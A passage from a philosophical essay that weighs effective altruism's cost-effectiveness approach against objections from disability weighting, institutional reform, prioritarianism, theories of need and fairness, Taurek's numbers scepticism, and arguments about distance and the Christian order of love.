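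Many disabled people and some philosophers object that such measures undervalue disabled people's lives. A weight of 0.237 implies that a year with clubfoot is worth 0.763 of a year without it. If a hospital could give ten more years of life to one of two patients who differ only in that one has clubfoot, saving the one with clubfoot would yield 7.63 QALYs and saving the other would yield 10. The patient with clubfoot already has the disability, and it would also weaken her claim to be saved. Philosophers call this double jeopardy.

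GiveWell's published weights avoid this result because the value of preventing a death varies by age and not by disability. But anyone who accepts MacAskill's definition of effective altruism will find it hard to justify ignoring disability. By his swap condition, saving the patient without clubfoot is as good as saving the patient with clubfoot and curing her foot, because either way one person ends up dead and one healthy. If saving her without curing her foot is equally good, the cure adds nothing, yet GiveWell values it at about 30 units.

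One response is to deny that the disability makes a life worse. This is plausible partly because researchers usually get disability weights by asking the general public to compare descriptions of health, and people who live with a condition often rate their lives higher than others expect. Some of the disadvantage may also come from stairs and prejudice rather than from the condition. But if the disability did no harm at all, donors would have no reason to pay for clubfoot treatment beyond the pain it relieves.

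A better response is to accept that the cure improves the outcome but hold that the two patients still have an equal claim to rescue. On this view, choosing between people according to how healthy they will be afterwards would be unfair, even if it produced more wellbeing. Effective altruists can accept this as one of the constraints that MacAskill and Pummer added to the definition, but they would then be relying on a principle of fairness that counts of life years do not include.

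Life-year measures are also badly suited to the woman's hospice, because they give little weight to benefits that last only hours. If night nursing costs $40 an hour, her $1,000 buys 25 hours. Even if every hour turned a state as bad as death into perfect health, the gift would produce only 0.0066 units. Preventing deaths scored 20, about 3,000 times as much. Someone who gives to the hospice is unlikely to value pain relief 3,000 times as highly as GiveWell does. She probably thinks that the way a life ends matters out of proportion to how long the ending takes, or she is moved by something other than the size of the benefit.

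A measure of wellbeing could capture some of what a measure of health leaves out, such as loneliness or shame in someone who is physically healthy. Some evaluators use the WELLBY, which Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* defines as a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, for one year. In 2023 GiveWell used this unit to compare StrongMinds, a charity that provides psychotherapy, with one of its life-saving programmes, and concluded that StrongMinds was less cost-effective. But GiveWell also said that analysing every outcome this way could change its moral weights.

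### Political change and the limits of measurement

Emily Clough's *Effective Altruism's Political Blind Spot* (2015) criticises effective altruists for treating the symptoms of poverty and neglecting the institutions that cause it, as do Srinivasan and Gabriel. *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (2020), by the political theorist Lechterman, develops this objection and explains why the method might favour small projects. Researchers can give bed nets to some villages and not to others and compare the results, but they can't assign people at random to countries with different health systems. Trials therefore tend to be small, local and short, and donors who insist on the best evidence will end up funding whatever researchers can test in this way.

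GiveWell's recommendations lend this some support. *Our Top Charities* lists four programmes, all of which deliver a simple health product or encourage parents to use one. It rates the evidence for three of them "exceptionally strong" and for the fourth "very strong". Meanwhile, the largest reductions in poverty and disease have often come from governments. Lechterman mentions Paraguay, which eliminated malaria through public policy, and China, where agricultural reforms helped lift 800 million people out of poverty.

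Lechterman adds that free services from abroad can do harm. They may reduce the pressure on a government to provide healthcare, draw skilled staff away from public agencies and discourage citizens from holding officials to account. These effects belong in the same calculation as the lives saved, but evaluators can only estimate them. GiveWell tries to account for the possibility that its grants displace government money, but displaced money is easier to count than lost political pressure, so the adjustment may miss much of the harm that worries Lechterman.

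MacAskill's definition doesn't limit evidence to randomised trials, so evaluators can also use surveys and statistical analysis of existing data. He points out that people in the movement have gone into think tanks and party politics. GiveWell made some grants in 2025 to promote policy change. If the critics are right that reform does more good than nets, effective altruists already have a reason to fund it, so the disagreement is about estimates.

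Berkey makes a similar but more general argument that no version of the critics' view is both plausible and inconsistent with the core commitments of effective altruism. He also thinks that unjust institutions are hard to attack successfully, and an interview with Berkey compares the critics to people who would have a doctor protest against a war instead of treating a wounded soldier. The comparison works against anyone who believes that direct aid is always a mistake, but Lechterman doesn't believe this. A donor is also more like someone deciding whether to pay for bandages or peace talks than like the doctor, and she can't assume that bandages will save more lives.

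The philosopher Alexander Dietz thinks that the critics' real complaint is about what people owe as a group. A hundred donors might each do the most good individually by buying nets, because one gift can't win a reform, even though their combined gifts could win one that did far more good. Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replies that this is not what the other critics mean. He may be right about them, but the problem Dietz describes is still real. Donors can partly solve it by pooling their money, as they do when they let GiveWell decide how to spend it.

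*Effective altruism and systemic change* (Broi, 2019) suggests that critics leave the core principles alone and question two working assumptions. One is that returns diminish, so that each extra dollar given to a cause does less good than the one before. The other is that donors can still find "low-hanging fruit", or cheap opportunities that others have missed. It is reasonable to assume diminishing returns for bed nets, because a charity can distribute them first where malaria is worst. But a political campaign may achieve nothing until it has enough supporters to pass a law, and then the last dollars do far more than the first. An evaluator who assumed diminishing returns would underrate the campaign without having made any mistake about values.

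Lechterman agrees with much of the case for reform. He argues that the possible gains are so large, and would reach so many future generations, that effective altruists should by their own standards make institutional change their main strategy. But he doubts that they can use their method to work out which reforms to support. Suppose donors could save 2,000 lives by spending $10 million on nets, at $5,000 a life. A campaign for a national malaria programme would cost the same and save 200,000 lives if it succeeded. The campaign is the better choice if the money raises its chance of success by more than one percentage point. No trial can show whether the increase would be two points or a fifth of a point, and political experts' estimates might well differ by more than that.

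Lechterman thinks that evaluators who want measurable results will come to favour superficial policy changes over deeper ones. He also warns that when rich donors pay for advocacy, they may drown out poorer people. Working out whom this money would drown out is harder than counting bed nets, and critics who urge effective altruists to enter politics seldom mention this risk.

This weakens the reply that the dispute is only about estimates. Effective altruists and their critics may share a standard and still be unable to apply it to the case that divides them. A donor must then choose between a benefit she can estimate fairly well and one that may be much larger but nobody can estimate. If she chooses the nets because their benefit is easier to estimate, she is expressing an attitude to uncertainty that her figures don't justify. But the critics have no better figures, and like Zuolo they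 argue mostly from successes.

### Justice apart from its effects

Some critics would still object if a perfect estimate showed that nets did more for people's wellbeing than any reform, because they believe that righting an injustice matters beyond its effect on welfare. Better data can't resolve this disagreement about what should be measured.

Lechterman thinks that effective altruists' reliance on numbers leads them to neglect values that are hard to quantify, above all freedom and equality. He gives the example of a slaveholder who never lays a hand on his slaves. They may be comfortable, and he may rarely interfere with them, but they are not free, since they depend on his goodwill for everything they do. Lechterman sees a milder form of this dependence when people rely on foreign donors for their healthcare, since the donors can withdraw their support at will.

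As evidence that this matters to poor people, Lechterman cites a survey of 60,000 people in 50 countries, in which respondents tended to talk more about powerlessness, shame and humiliation than about physical pain. But a welfarist can also count shame and humiliation, because they make people's lives go worse, and can conclude that an evaluator who measures only health and income has measured wellbeing badly. The contented slave supports Lechterman's point better. If the slave has been wronged even though his life is going well, something matters that even a perfect measure of wellbeing would leave out.

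In principle, an evaluator could give justice a moral weight. Suppose a legal campaign that forces a government to provide the malaria care it owes its citizens yields 12 units of welfare per $1,000, compared with 20 for nets. Someone who thinks correcting the injustice is itself worth more than the 8-unit difference should fund the campaign. She would have to defend the value she gives to justice, just as GiveWell has to defend its 100. Many people who care about justice would refuse to name a number, as some respondents in Ghana and Kenya refused to set a price on a child's life.

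She can add those 8 units under Berkey's commitments but not under MacAskill's definition. Even on Berkey's account, she will have to correct GiveWell's rankings herself.

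## Need: helping the worst off and doing the most good

Many donors would adjust GiveWell's rankings for need before adjusting them for justice. They want their money to go to whoever is worst off, and effective altruists sometimes seem to want the same. The Centre for Effective Altruism writes of helping "those that need it the most", but also of prioritizing actions that benefit more lives over those that benefit a few. A donor can't always do both, and the conflict is easy to miss because people use "need" to mean different things.

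Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and three patients who want it. Ada is dying, and the dose would give her another week. Ben is seriously ill but not dying, and it would cure him. A mistake by the hospital made Carla as ill as Ben, but the drug would only ease her symptoms. Ada is the worst off, Ben would benefit most, and Carla arguably has the strongest claim, because the hospital owes her something it doesn't owe the others. A rule of treating whoever needs the drug most seems to favour Ada, but a doctor could just as naturally say that Ben needs it more, since it would do so little for Ada.

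### Ten to fifteen, or fifty to sixty

For the same cost, a donor can raise one person's wellbeing from 10 to 15 or another's from 50 to 60. A utilitarian helps the second person, who gains more, but a prioritarian may help the first, who is worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines prioritarianism as scoring an outcome by g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ), where each w is one person's wellbeing and g is a function that always rises with wellbeing, but more slowly the better off the person is. The square root is one such function, and −1/w is another that gives the worse off much more priority.

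| Rule | One person, 10 to 15 | One person, 50 to 60 | Two people, 50 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (add the gains) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Prioritarian (square roots) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.35 |
| Steeper prioritarian (−1/w) | 0.033 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |

The square-root formula narrowly favors helping the worse-off person, unless the same money would help two of the better-off people. Under the steeper formula, it would have to help eleven of them. Every prioritarian formula favors the better-off group once that group is large enough. A strict rule of greatest need always favors the worst-off person, even if the money could help a million people at 50. The exact version of that rule, leximin, ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares and uses the next worst off only to break ties.

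How steep the formula is can matter as much as whether a donor is a prioritarian. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, discusses Nagel's case of a family that can move to a city, where a disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where a healthy child would flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child at 20 and the disabled child at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child. The suburb has the higher utilitarian total, 34 to 30, and it still comes out ahead, 8.00 to 7.63, when the square roots of the children's levels are added instead. The city ranks higher only under something like the steeper formula, and then only slightly.

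Parfit's units measure benefit, so rising from 9 to 10 is as large a gain as rising from 99 to 100. A dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and a prioritarian gives extra weight to that already larger benefit. Prioritarianism also differs from a concern for equality. If inequality were bad in itself, Parfit argues, blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement, although it would help nobody. A prioritarian sees nothing good in blinding them, because she cares how badly off people are, not how they compare with others.

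Prioritarianism has its own difficulty with risk. In *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, Ord (2015) objects that it sometimes favours acts that increase inequality, lower the total and give everyone worse prospects. Suppose one programme will leave two people both at 100 or both at 0, on a coin toss, while another will certainly leave one at 49 and the other at 40. The first gives each person an expected 50 and always leaves them equally well off. Yet if a prioritarian adds up the square roots of their wellbeing, the second scores 13.3 and the first an expected 10. She can avoid this result by applying the formula to people's prospects instead of to how their lives turn out, but then she no longer gives priority to those who turn out badly off.

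The woman with $1,000 must also decide whether "badly off" refers to someone's condition at one moment or to their life as a whole. Parfit argues in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that past suffering counts, so we should ask whose life would have gone worst. An eighty-year-old dying in pain may be the worst-off person in a town this week, but over whole lives a child who dies of malaria at two is worse off, because the child has had so much less life.

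### What makes something a need

So far need has meant only a low level of wellbeing, but some philosophers think it is a distinct idea. An arsonist needs a match, but only because of what he wants to do with it, and nobody has a reason to hand him one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains how David Wiggins distinguishes such cases from needs that matter morally. Wiggins calls a need vital if going without would do grave harm, the person can't adapt to going without, and hardly anything else would do instead. Metapsychology's *The Philosophy of Need* reports his complaint that maximisers ignore this difference and so let the preferences of many people override the vital needs of a few.

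James Griffin replies with the example of a group of scholars who would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment. The equipment serves their health, which is a need, while the extension is only something they want, yet it would be odd to insist on the equipment. He is right about the scholars, but they are choosing between two goods for themselves. Wiggins is worried about cases where one group gets its library and another goes without medicine, and the scholars' preference doesn't settle those.

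Prevention raises a different problem. On Wiggins's account, a person needs something only if she has it in every realistic future in which she escapes harm. Most children without a malaria net escape serious harm anyway, so hardly any of them would seem to need one. In *To Have a Need*, Colton (2023) rejects this result, pointing out that people need seatbelts and vaccinations even if luck would have spared them. On his account, a person can need whatever makes her safer. A donor who gives by need has to accept a view like this, or she will always prefer treating the sick to preventing illness.

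Writers on health care often divide need into two parts: the gap between a patient's health and the health she could reasonably want, and whether any treatment would narrow that gap. A patient can't need a treatment that would do nothing for her. So although Ada has the larger gap, Ben has the greater need for the drug. Herlitz (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, argues that any reasonable principle of need must combine the two parts and will therefore leave some choices open. Hospitals can add further principles, impose an exact ranking or let doctors decide. Niklas Juth, an ethicist quoted in Uppsala University's *Measuring need, not ranking suffering* (2025), makes a related point about severity, which health services often use to set priorities. He thinks severity can't guide decisions about whom to treat until someone explains why it matters.

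Most people want a principle of need to stop many small benefits from outweighing much larger benefits to people who are worse off. Suppose $10,000 can either cure 10,000 people of mild hay fever, raising each from 0.99 to 1 on a scale of health, or cure 100 people of a severe cancer, raising each from 0.1 to 1. Adding up the gains in health favours treating the hay fever, by 100 to 90. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each person's health before adding would favour treating the cancer, by 68 to 50. But if the price of the hay fever treatment fell from $1 to 70 cents per person, the same money would cure about 14,300 people, and this prioritarian would leave the cancer patients untreated.

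One proposal sets two thresholds, say at 0.2 and 0.8. Benefits to people above the upper threshold can never outweigh benefits to people below the lower one, though either group can be traded off against the people in between. No number of hay fever sufferers can then outweigh the cancer patients, but enough moderately ill patients can, and enough hay fever sufferers can outweigh the moderately ill. An official who can fund only one of the three treatments may therefore find that whichever she picks, another is better.

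The public doesn't seem to hold any single principle. In *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, Cookson and Dolan describe a study in which small groups discussed how to choose among four patients. The participants seemed to want a mixture of need, maximising and equality.

### Need alone, and the rule of rescue

Relief workers in wars and disasters have a simpler rule. Under the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement's principle of impartiality, they help people according to need alone, regardless of nationality, race, religion or politics, and put the most urgent cases first. Effective altruists agree with nearly all of this, but they also consider what a treatment costs, which has no bearing on how badly someone needs it.

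A malaria charity might be able to supply nets for $5 each in villages near the road and $50 each in villages in the hills, where children are in equal danger. With $1,000, it could protect 18 children in each place, or 200 near the road. Someone who follows need alone may feel that leaving out the hills punishes children for where they live. But the other 182 children near the road need nets just as much, so need alone doesn't justify leaving them out either. Giving according to need is most useful for ruling out favouritism, and offers little guidance on how to spend a fixed budget on people who are all in the same danger.

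In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen named another rival to cost-effectiveness, the rule of rescue. This is the feeling that we must save an identified person in danger almost regardless of cost, even when the money would prevent more deaths among unidentified people. A town that spends $1.1 million on freeing a trapped miner could have prevented about 200 deaths by buying malaria nets, at GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per death prevented. Shepley Orr and Jonathan Wolff suggest that institutions should mostly use cost-effectiveness to decide which tools of rescue to pay for, and that doctors should then do what they can for the patient in front of them.

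A donor choosing between charities is more like the institution, because nobody is drowning in front of her. This is a little awkward for Singer, because his pond case has the features that trigger the urge to rescue. A donor of nets never learns which child she saved, but being anonymous doesn't make that child any better off, so the rule of rescue can't be based on need. A better argument for saving the miner is that he faces almost certain death, while each child faces a small risk. That is true when the money is spent, but some of the children will have died by the end of the season.

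### Taurek's coin

A more radical doubt is whether 200 deaths are worse than one. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines that he owns a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and each of the other five needs a fifth. Most people think he should save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance, and would do the same if it were fifty against one.

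Taurek has two main arguments. The first is that if David were his friend, he could give David the drug without acting wrongly. But merely liking someone is a poor excuse for escaping a real duty. An army doctor who owed the drug to five soldiers, for example, couldn't give it to a foreign friend instead. Taurek concludes that he never had a duty to save the five. The second argument supposes that the drug belongs to David. Taurek thinks David may surely keep it. If someone tells David that five deaths would be worse than his own, he can ask "Worse for whom?", since each of the six stands to lose only one life. If David may prefer his own survival, Taurek sees no reason why someone else may not prefer it too.

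In his 1978 reply to Taurek, Parfit accepts that David may keep the drug, but thinks this is a permission to put *oneself* first, which doesn't extend to bystanders. He adds that Taurek's reasoning justifies much more than flipping a coin to decide whom to save. Taurek himself accepts, as few people will, that a bystander may save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life, since the first stranger could permissibly have chosen to keep his arm.

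Parfit also defends adding up different people's suffering. Taurek writes that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine. Parfit agrees, but replies that a person who has fifty headaches over a year suffers more than if she had one, although she never feels them all at once. He sees no reason why the suffering should stop adding up when fifty people have one headache each.

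Parfit suspects that so many people refuse to let headaches outweigh something terrible because they care about whoever would be worst off. He tests this by asking whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind, or any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Someone who objected to adding would have to save the one person's sight, however many blind people there were. If that seems wrong to her, her objection was about need. I find this persuasive for the headaches, though it doesn't answer David's question.

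Other critics have objected to tossing a coin. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* accepts that numbers count but grants that a coin toss might be right when choosing between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001, because giving everyone a chance could be worth more than saving one more life.

Taurek would let the woman give her $1,000 to the hospice, since the money is hers and no stranger has a claim to it. A serious drawback of his view is that she would also have no reason to choose a malaria charity that saves fifty children over one that saves a single different child.

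### Broome on fairness

In *Kamm on fairness*, John Broome (1998) agrees with Taurek about the coin, arguing that tossing it is the only fair way to choose between the five and the one. But unlike Taurek, he argues that we should save the five anyway, because the greater good overrides fairness.

His theory is that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is one kind of reason for someone to have a good, namely that others owe it to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on needs gives an example. One person is 1,000 kilocalories short of a healthy diet, another is 500 short, and there are 600 to share. If their claims are as strong as their shortfalls are large, the first gets 400 and the second 200, two-fifths of what each lacks. The first is then still 600 short and the second 300. Someone troubled by this gap could instead give them 550 and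 50, leaving both 450 short. Minimising total unmet need doesn't settle which division is better, because 900 kilocalories are missing either way.

When nobody can divide the good, as with a kidney, Broome recommends a weighted lottery, in which a patient whose claim is twice as strong as her rival's gets a two-thirds chance. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2015) reply in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths* that the right weights are almost impossible to work out. The theory is also purely comparative. As quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome accepts that fairness is perfectly achieved if all the candidates get nothing. According to *To be fair*, several later writers have wanted to add a non-comparative kind of fairness. Broome can reply that he never meant fairness to be the only thing that matters. In *Fairness versus doing the most good* (1994), he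 treats fairness and doing the most good as separate aims that can conflict when hospitals ration care, and discusses how a rationing plan in Oregon dealt with disability.

Broome's theory applies less clearly to private giving. Patients have claims on a public hospital. But if Taurek is right that strangers have no claim on his drug, neither the dying nor children at risk of malaria have a claim on the woman's $1,000, and she can't treat them unfairly in Broome's sense. She would have to ask who needs the money, or whom it would help most.

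### Temkin's pluralism

Larry Temkin gave a series of lectures on global need, announced in the University of Oxford's *2017 Lectures*. The first dealt with effective altruism, pluralism and Singer's pond example, and in 2022 he published a book based on the series, *Being Good in a World of Need*. Pluralists think that several values bear on what we should do, and that no single value can be used to measure the others. A pluralist donor could agree that raising someone from 50 to 60 does more good than raising someone else from 10 to 15, and still see justice or compassion as a reason to help the second person.

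Temkin also denies that value simply adds up. In Marginal Revolution's *Larry Temkin takes half a red pill* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen calls him mostly in favour of effective altruism but doubts that he would bet the world's population, double or nothing, with a 51 per cent chance of winning. Someone who maximises the expected number of lives should take that bet, since it raises the expected number by 2 per cent. For the same reason she should accept it each time it is offered, and after ten rounds the chance that anyone is left is about one in 840.

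Much of Temkin's book is about whether aid works. The University of Oxford's *Being Good in a World of Need* mentions his concern that aid agencies may overlook or cover up the harm they do. Picchio's review describes the book's central thesis as a caution that contributing to aid is more ethically troubling than some influential writers, including Temkin, had suggested. O'Brien (2025), in a review also titled *Being Good in a World of Need*, stresses that Temkin has no doubt that rich people have obligations to people in need. But Temkin doubts that anyone knows quite what those obligations are, whereas many effective altruists think they are fairly clear.

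In *Being Good in a World of Uncertainty*, a reply to Temkin, Lechterman accepts Temkin's critical view of effective altruism and asks what should follow from it. He urges Temkin to defend the urgency of global poverty despite the doubts about aid, and proposes a broader idea of effectiveness and more attention to global institutions. This seems the right response to those doubts, because effective altruists have to subtract whatever harm a charity does. But it doesn't address Temkin's pluralism, which raises a practical problem. A pluralist who won't say how much compassion counts against a larger benefit can still judge individual cases, but this is of little help to an adviser comparing hundreds of charities.

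### Which views of need the definition can hold

Prioritarianism passes MacAskill's swap test, as the example of Ruth and Luis showed. So does a view that puts people below some threshold first, whoever they are.

The strict rule of greatest need only just fits effective altruism. It passes the swap test, and it gives priority to the larger group when people are equally badly off, so it requires curing twenty blind people before curing two others. But MacAskill and Pummer say that the project involves at least limited aggregation, on which both the number of people helped and the size of each benefit matter. Under the strict rule, neither can outweigh the smallest gain to the worst off. Taurek's view doesn't fit at all, because he would toss a coin to decide between the twenty and the two.

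Claims are harder to fit into MacAskill's definition. If a doctor gives the only dose to one of two equally ill patients, their combined wellbeing is the same whether she tossed a coin or picked her favourite. The definition can include fairness as a constraint, as it might include the hospital's debt to Carla. But Broome treats fairness as a reason that a greater good can outweigh, and the definition has no room for reasons of that kind. It also has no room for Temkin's pluralism, except as a separate project.

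So if the woman prefers the hospice because dying people are worst off, her reason is one effective altruists can accept. But it would have to outweigh a very large difference, since by GiveWell's weights preventing malaria deaths did about 3,000 times as much good as night nursing. On the steeper prioritarian formula, a small benefit to a hospice patient counts 3,000 times as much as the same benefit to a child only if the patient has about 1/55 of the child's wellbeing, and a child who would otherwise die at two can hardly be called better off than the patient.

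## Proximity: whether nearness or nationality should count

The hospice is near the woman in several ways, most of which have nothing to do with distance. It is two miles from her house, she knows the nurses, she can see how they treat their patients, and hardly anyone outside the town will ever give to it. People who believe that charity begins at home could have any of these facts in mind.

### What usually comes with distance

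*Fellow Strangers* (Hartford 2021) lists what tends to accompany physical nearness. We often have closer relationships with people nearby, know more about what they need, and can help them more cheaply and reliably. Their suffering is harder to ignore, and fewer other people may be able to help. Almost everyone agrees that some of these factors matter. The dispute is over whether nearness itself matters apart from them.

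The woman can test her reasons by changing one fact at a time. Suppose she had moved to the other side of the world after her father's funeral. If she still wanted to thank the nurses, her reason would be gratitude, which doesn't weaken with distance. Now suppose a hospice full of strangers opened next door to her new house. If she felt no special pull towards it, nearness by itself was probably never her reason. Knowledge may even count against her father's hospice. She knows its nurses are kind, but she probably has no estimate of what another $1,000 would change for its patients, whereas researchers have tested malaria nets in trials.

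### Unger's cases

Singer argued in 1972 that distance makes no moral difference in itself. The philosopher Peter Unger tried to show in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) that people's reactions support this view if they compare the right cases.

He starts with a puzzle about two cases. In the first, the driver of a vintage Mercedes meets a bird-watcher who has cut his leg on barbed wire while trespassing. The man will lose the leg unless someone drives him to hospital, but the driver leaves him there because the blood would ruin the leather seats, which would cost over $5,000 to restore. In the second, someone throws away a UNICEF appeal, and over thirty more children die than if she had sent $100. Most people condemn the driver and excuse the person who threw away the appeal. Yet helping would have cost the driver over fifty times as much, and would have saved only the leg of a man who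 was partly to blame for his injury.

GiveWell's current estimates put the cost of saving a child far above Unger's figure. His comparison still holds, because $5,000 would pay for enough bed nets to prevent almost one death on average.

Unger then varies the two cases to find out which difference explains the reactions.

| Case | Starting point | What changes | How most people judge the refusal |
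|---|---|---|---|
| Bungalow Compound | UNICEF appeal | The dying children live within a few blocks of the donor's holiday home in Haiti | Not wrong |
| CB Radios | Injured man | He is ten miles away and calls for help by radio | Seriously wrong |
| Long Drive | Injured man | He is a Bolivian whom an American driver meets in Bolivia | Seriously wrong |
| Wealthy Drivers | CB Radios | Three richer drivers are closer to him, and all refuse | Seriously wrong |
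| Emergency Envelope | UNICEF appeal | A hurricane has just put more children in danger | Not wrong |

Unger tests physical distance by bringing the children close in Bungalow Compound and moving the injured man away in CB Radios. Neither change alters the verdict. He also uses CB Radios to test whether the driver has to see the injury, and adds that leaving the man would still be seriously wrong if the man had signalled in Morse code. In Long Drive the man is close but foreign, and in Wealthy Drivers other people could help him.

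Unger's own explanation is that people respond to how conspicuous a need is. A bleeding man at a crossroads gets our attention in a way that an appeal in an envelope doesn't, but he thinks this difference doesn't matter morally. He compares people who ignore such appeals to ordinary slaveholders before the American Civil War, who saw nothing wrong in what so many of their decent neighbours were doing.

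Unger's evidence is thin. He informally asked students, colleagues and friends over some years, and when he tried to have the cases tested properly, no graduate student would take on the work. His comparisons also prove less than he needs. They suggest that nearness is neither necessary nor sufficient to create a duty, but a factor can still make a difference without being either, as smoking does for lung cancer.

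He also limits his argument to strangers. He accepts that there may be a very strong moral reason to meet the dire needs of one's closest relatives.

### Kamm's matched cases

The philosopher Frances Kamm believes that physical distance can matter in itself. To show this, she constructs pairs of cases that differ only in distance. In her Near Alone case, a traveller in a foreign country passes a pond where many children are drowning. Only she can help, and she can save one child by putting $500 into a machine that will certainly scoop the child out. In Far Alone, the traveller knows that children are drowning in a distant part of the country, and again only she can save one by putting $500 into a machine.

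The two cases have the same cost, certainty of success, method of rescue and number of possible helpers, and neither involves a relationship with the children. Kamm judges that the traveller has a strong obligation in Near Alone and a weaker one in Far Alone. She answers the possible objection that the near children are simply more conspicuous by making the far children's plight just as vivid to the traveller, and she still finds the obligation weaker.

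Kamm (2012), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, asks whether philosophers have described the problem correctly. They usually ask whether we have a stronger duty to strangers near us just because they are near. But a person can also be near a threat to someone far away. A hiker might notice a tank leaking poison into a river that will reach a village a hundred miles downstream. Or she might be far from a drowning man while her boat is moored beside him. Anyone who thinks nearness matters has to decide which of these distances count.

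Those who think nearness counts also have to explain why it would matter. Kamm suggests that morality permits us to give extra weight to our own lives and projects, and that in return we have a special responsibility for what happens around us. The idea is attractive, but it is unclear why this responsibility should cover our surroundings rather than, say, the harms we profit from or the problems we have the skills to solve.

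Other people don't always share Kamm's judgement about distance. In one experiment, psychologists described two bystanders, one near a person in danger and one far away. Participants thought the near bystander had the stronger obligation when being close made that bystander better able to help, but not when both could send the same warning by text message. The experiment doesn't test every kind of distance Kamm has in mind, but it suggests that ordinary people care about nearness largely because it makes help more effective.

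Nearness can be useful for dividing up work. If ten people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble, a rule that the closest one goes in prevents confusion and delay. But the rule works only if the closest person can help. The people closest to a child with malaria are often too poor to pay for treatment, so a donor who leaves the problem to them leaves the child without help.

Hartford proposes a compromise that separates whether an act is wrong from how much blame the person deserves. She holds that blame depends on how much concern for others the act reveals. Walking past a drowning child and deleting an appeal to help a distant one may be equally wrong, but walking past the drowning child reveals a far more disturbing indifference.

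Hartford's distinction helps with an awkward objection to Singer and Unger. Suppose a man wearing an $11,000 suit comes upon the pond. If distance is irrelevant, it seems that he should let the child drown, sell the suit and save two children abroad. On her distinction, people can recoil from a man who would do this because of what he would have to be like, without thinking that distance affects what is right. But many people would insist that leaving the child to drown is *wrong*, and her distinction alone can't explain that.

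Whichever charity the woman chooses, she will give from home, and many other people could give to either. This makes her situation different from that of someone standing at the pond. Even if Kamm is right about her two cases, it doesn't follow that dying patients have a stronger claim to a donation because they are two miles away.

### The order of love

Christian writers have their own account of why some people come first, the *ordo amoris*, or order of love. Augustine defines virtue as the order of love in *The City of God*, where he is mainly concerned that people should love God above the things God made. In *On Christian Doctrine*, which discusses love of neighbour, he argues that we should love everyone equally, but that since we can't help everyone, we should look after those whom time, place or circumstance has brought closer to us.

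Augustine compares helping the people near us to drawing lots. If two people need something that only one can have, and neither has a greater need or a closer tie to the giver, the fairest way to choose is by lot. He thinks that who happens to be near us is, in effect, the result of such a draw. On this account, closeness helps us choose whom to help when we can't help everyone, but it doesn't make their good more important.

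In his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas gives closeness more weight, arguing that we should favour those most closely connected with us. But he also holds that people are connected in different ways, and that each connection calls for a different kind of benefit. Kinship concerns natural matters, citizenship civic ones, and shared faith spiritual ones. So for Aquinas, family doesn't always come before fellow citizens, or fellow citizens before everyone else.

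Aquinas also makes an exception for urgent need. He writes that in certain cases we ought to help a stranger in extreme necessity rather than our own father, if the father's need is less urgent. In his article on almsgiving, available in Latin and English at aquinas.cc, he adds that nobody is bound to relieve everyone in need, but that people are bound to give alms from their surplus and to help both those whose need is extreme and those whom no one else would help.

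J. D. Vance, the US vice president, brought this tradition into politics in late January 2025, in an interview about immigration with the Fox News host Sean Hannity. RealClearReligion's *Ordering Our Loves for the Good of All* (2025) reports that he called it a Christian idea to love one's family first, then one's neighbour, community and fellow citizens, and "after that" to focus on the rest of the world. New Oxford Review's *The Right Ordering of Love in the Political Sphere* notes that he also denied that putting nearer people first meant hating outsiders. The former British politician Rory Stewart called this view more pagan than Christian. According to ChurchLeaders' *Pope Francis Appears To Correct JD Vance on the 'Ordo Amoris'*, Vance replied that people should google "ordo amoris" and that denying a "hierarchy of obligations" went against common sense.

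Pope Francis responded in a letter dated 10 February, the *Letter of the Holy Father to the bishops of the United States* (Vatican, 2025), which opens with migration and the dignity of every human being. In a later passage, quoted in McCarthy's *'Ordo Amoris' according to JD Vance and Pope Francis* (2026), he denies that Christian love is "a concentric expansion of interests". Religion News Service's *Pope Francis takes aim at Vance's definition of 'ordo amoris'* (2025) reports that he found the true order of love in the parable of the Good Samaritan, in a fraternity open to everyone.

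Vance may have meant that we owe more to our relatives than to strangers with similar needs. Aquinas agrees with that, and so do most people. Vance could also have meant that strangers must wait until we have cared for everyone closer. Aquinas disagrees with that, because he thinks a stranger can come before one's own father. The rest of the world might also wait for ever under this stricter reading, since no country runs out of people who need help. The theologian Stephen Pope, whom Contending Modernities quotes, makes a similar point against another defender of the order of love. He argues that although we can't love every neighbour to the same degree, this doesn't justify ignoring the rest of humanity.

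The parable supports Francis on nationality more than on distance. The Samaritan helps a man from a rival people, but, like Unger's driver in Bolivia, he finds the man lying beside the road he is travelling on. The story doesn't cover the choice between helping the man on the road and helping a hundred people the traveller will never meet.

Aquinas's exception doesn't settle the woman's choice either. Later commentators took extreme need to mean that a person will probably die without immediate help. A child with severe malaria is in extreme need, but most children who receive nets are not. The hospice patients are dying, but no nurse can save them. The exception covers nets only if preventing extreme need is as urgent as relieving it, which goes beyond Aquinas's example.

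### Fellow citizens

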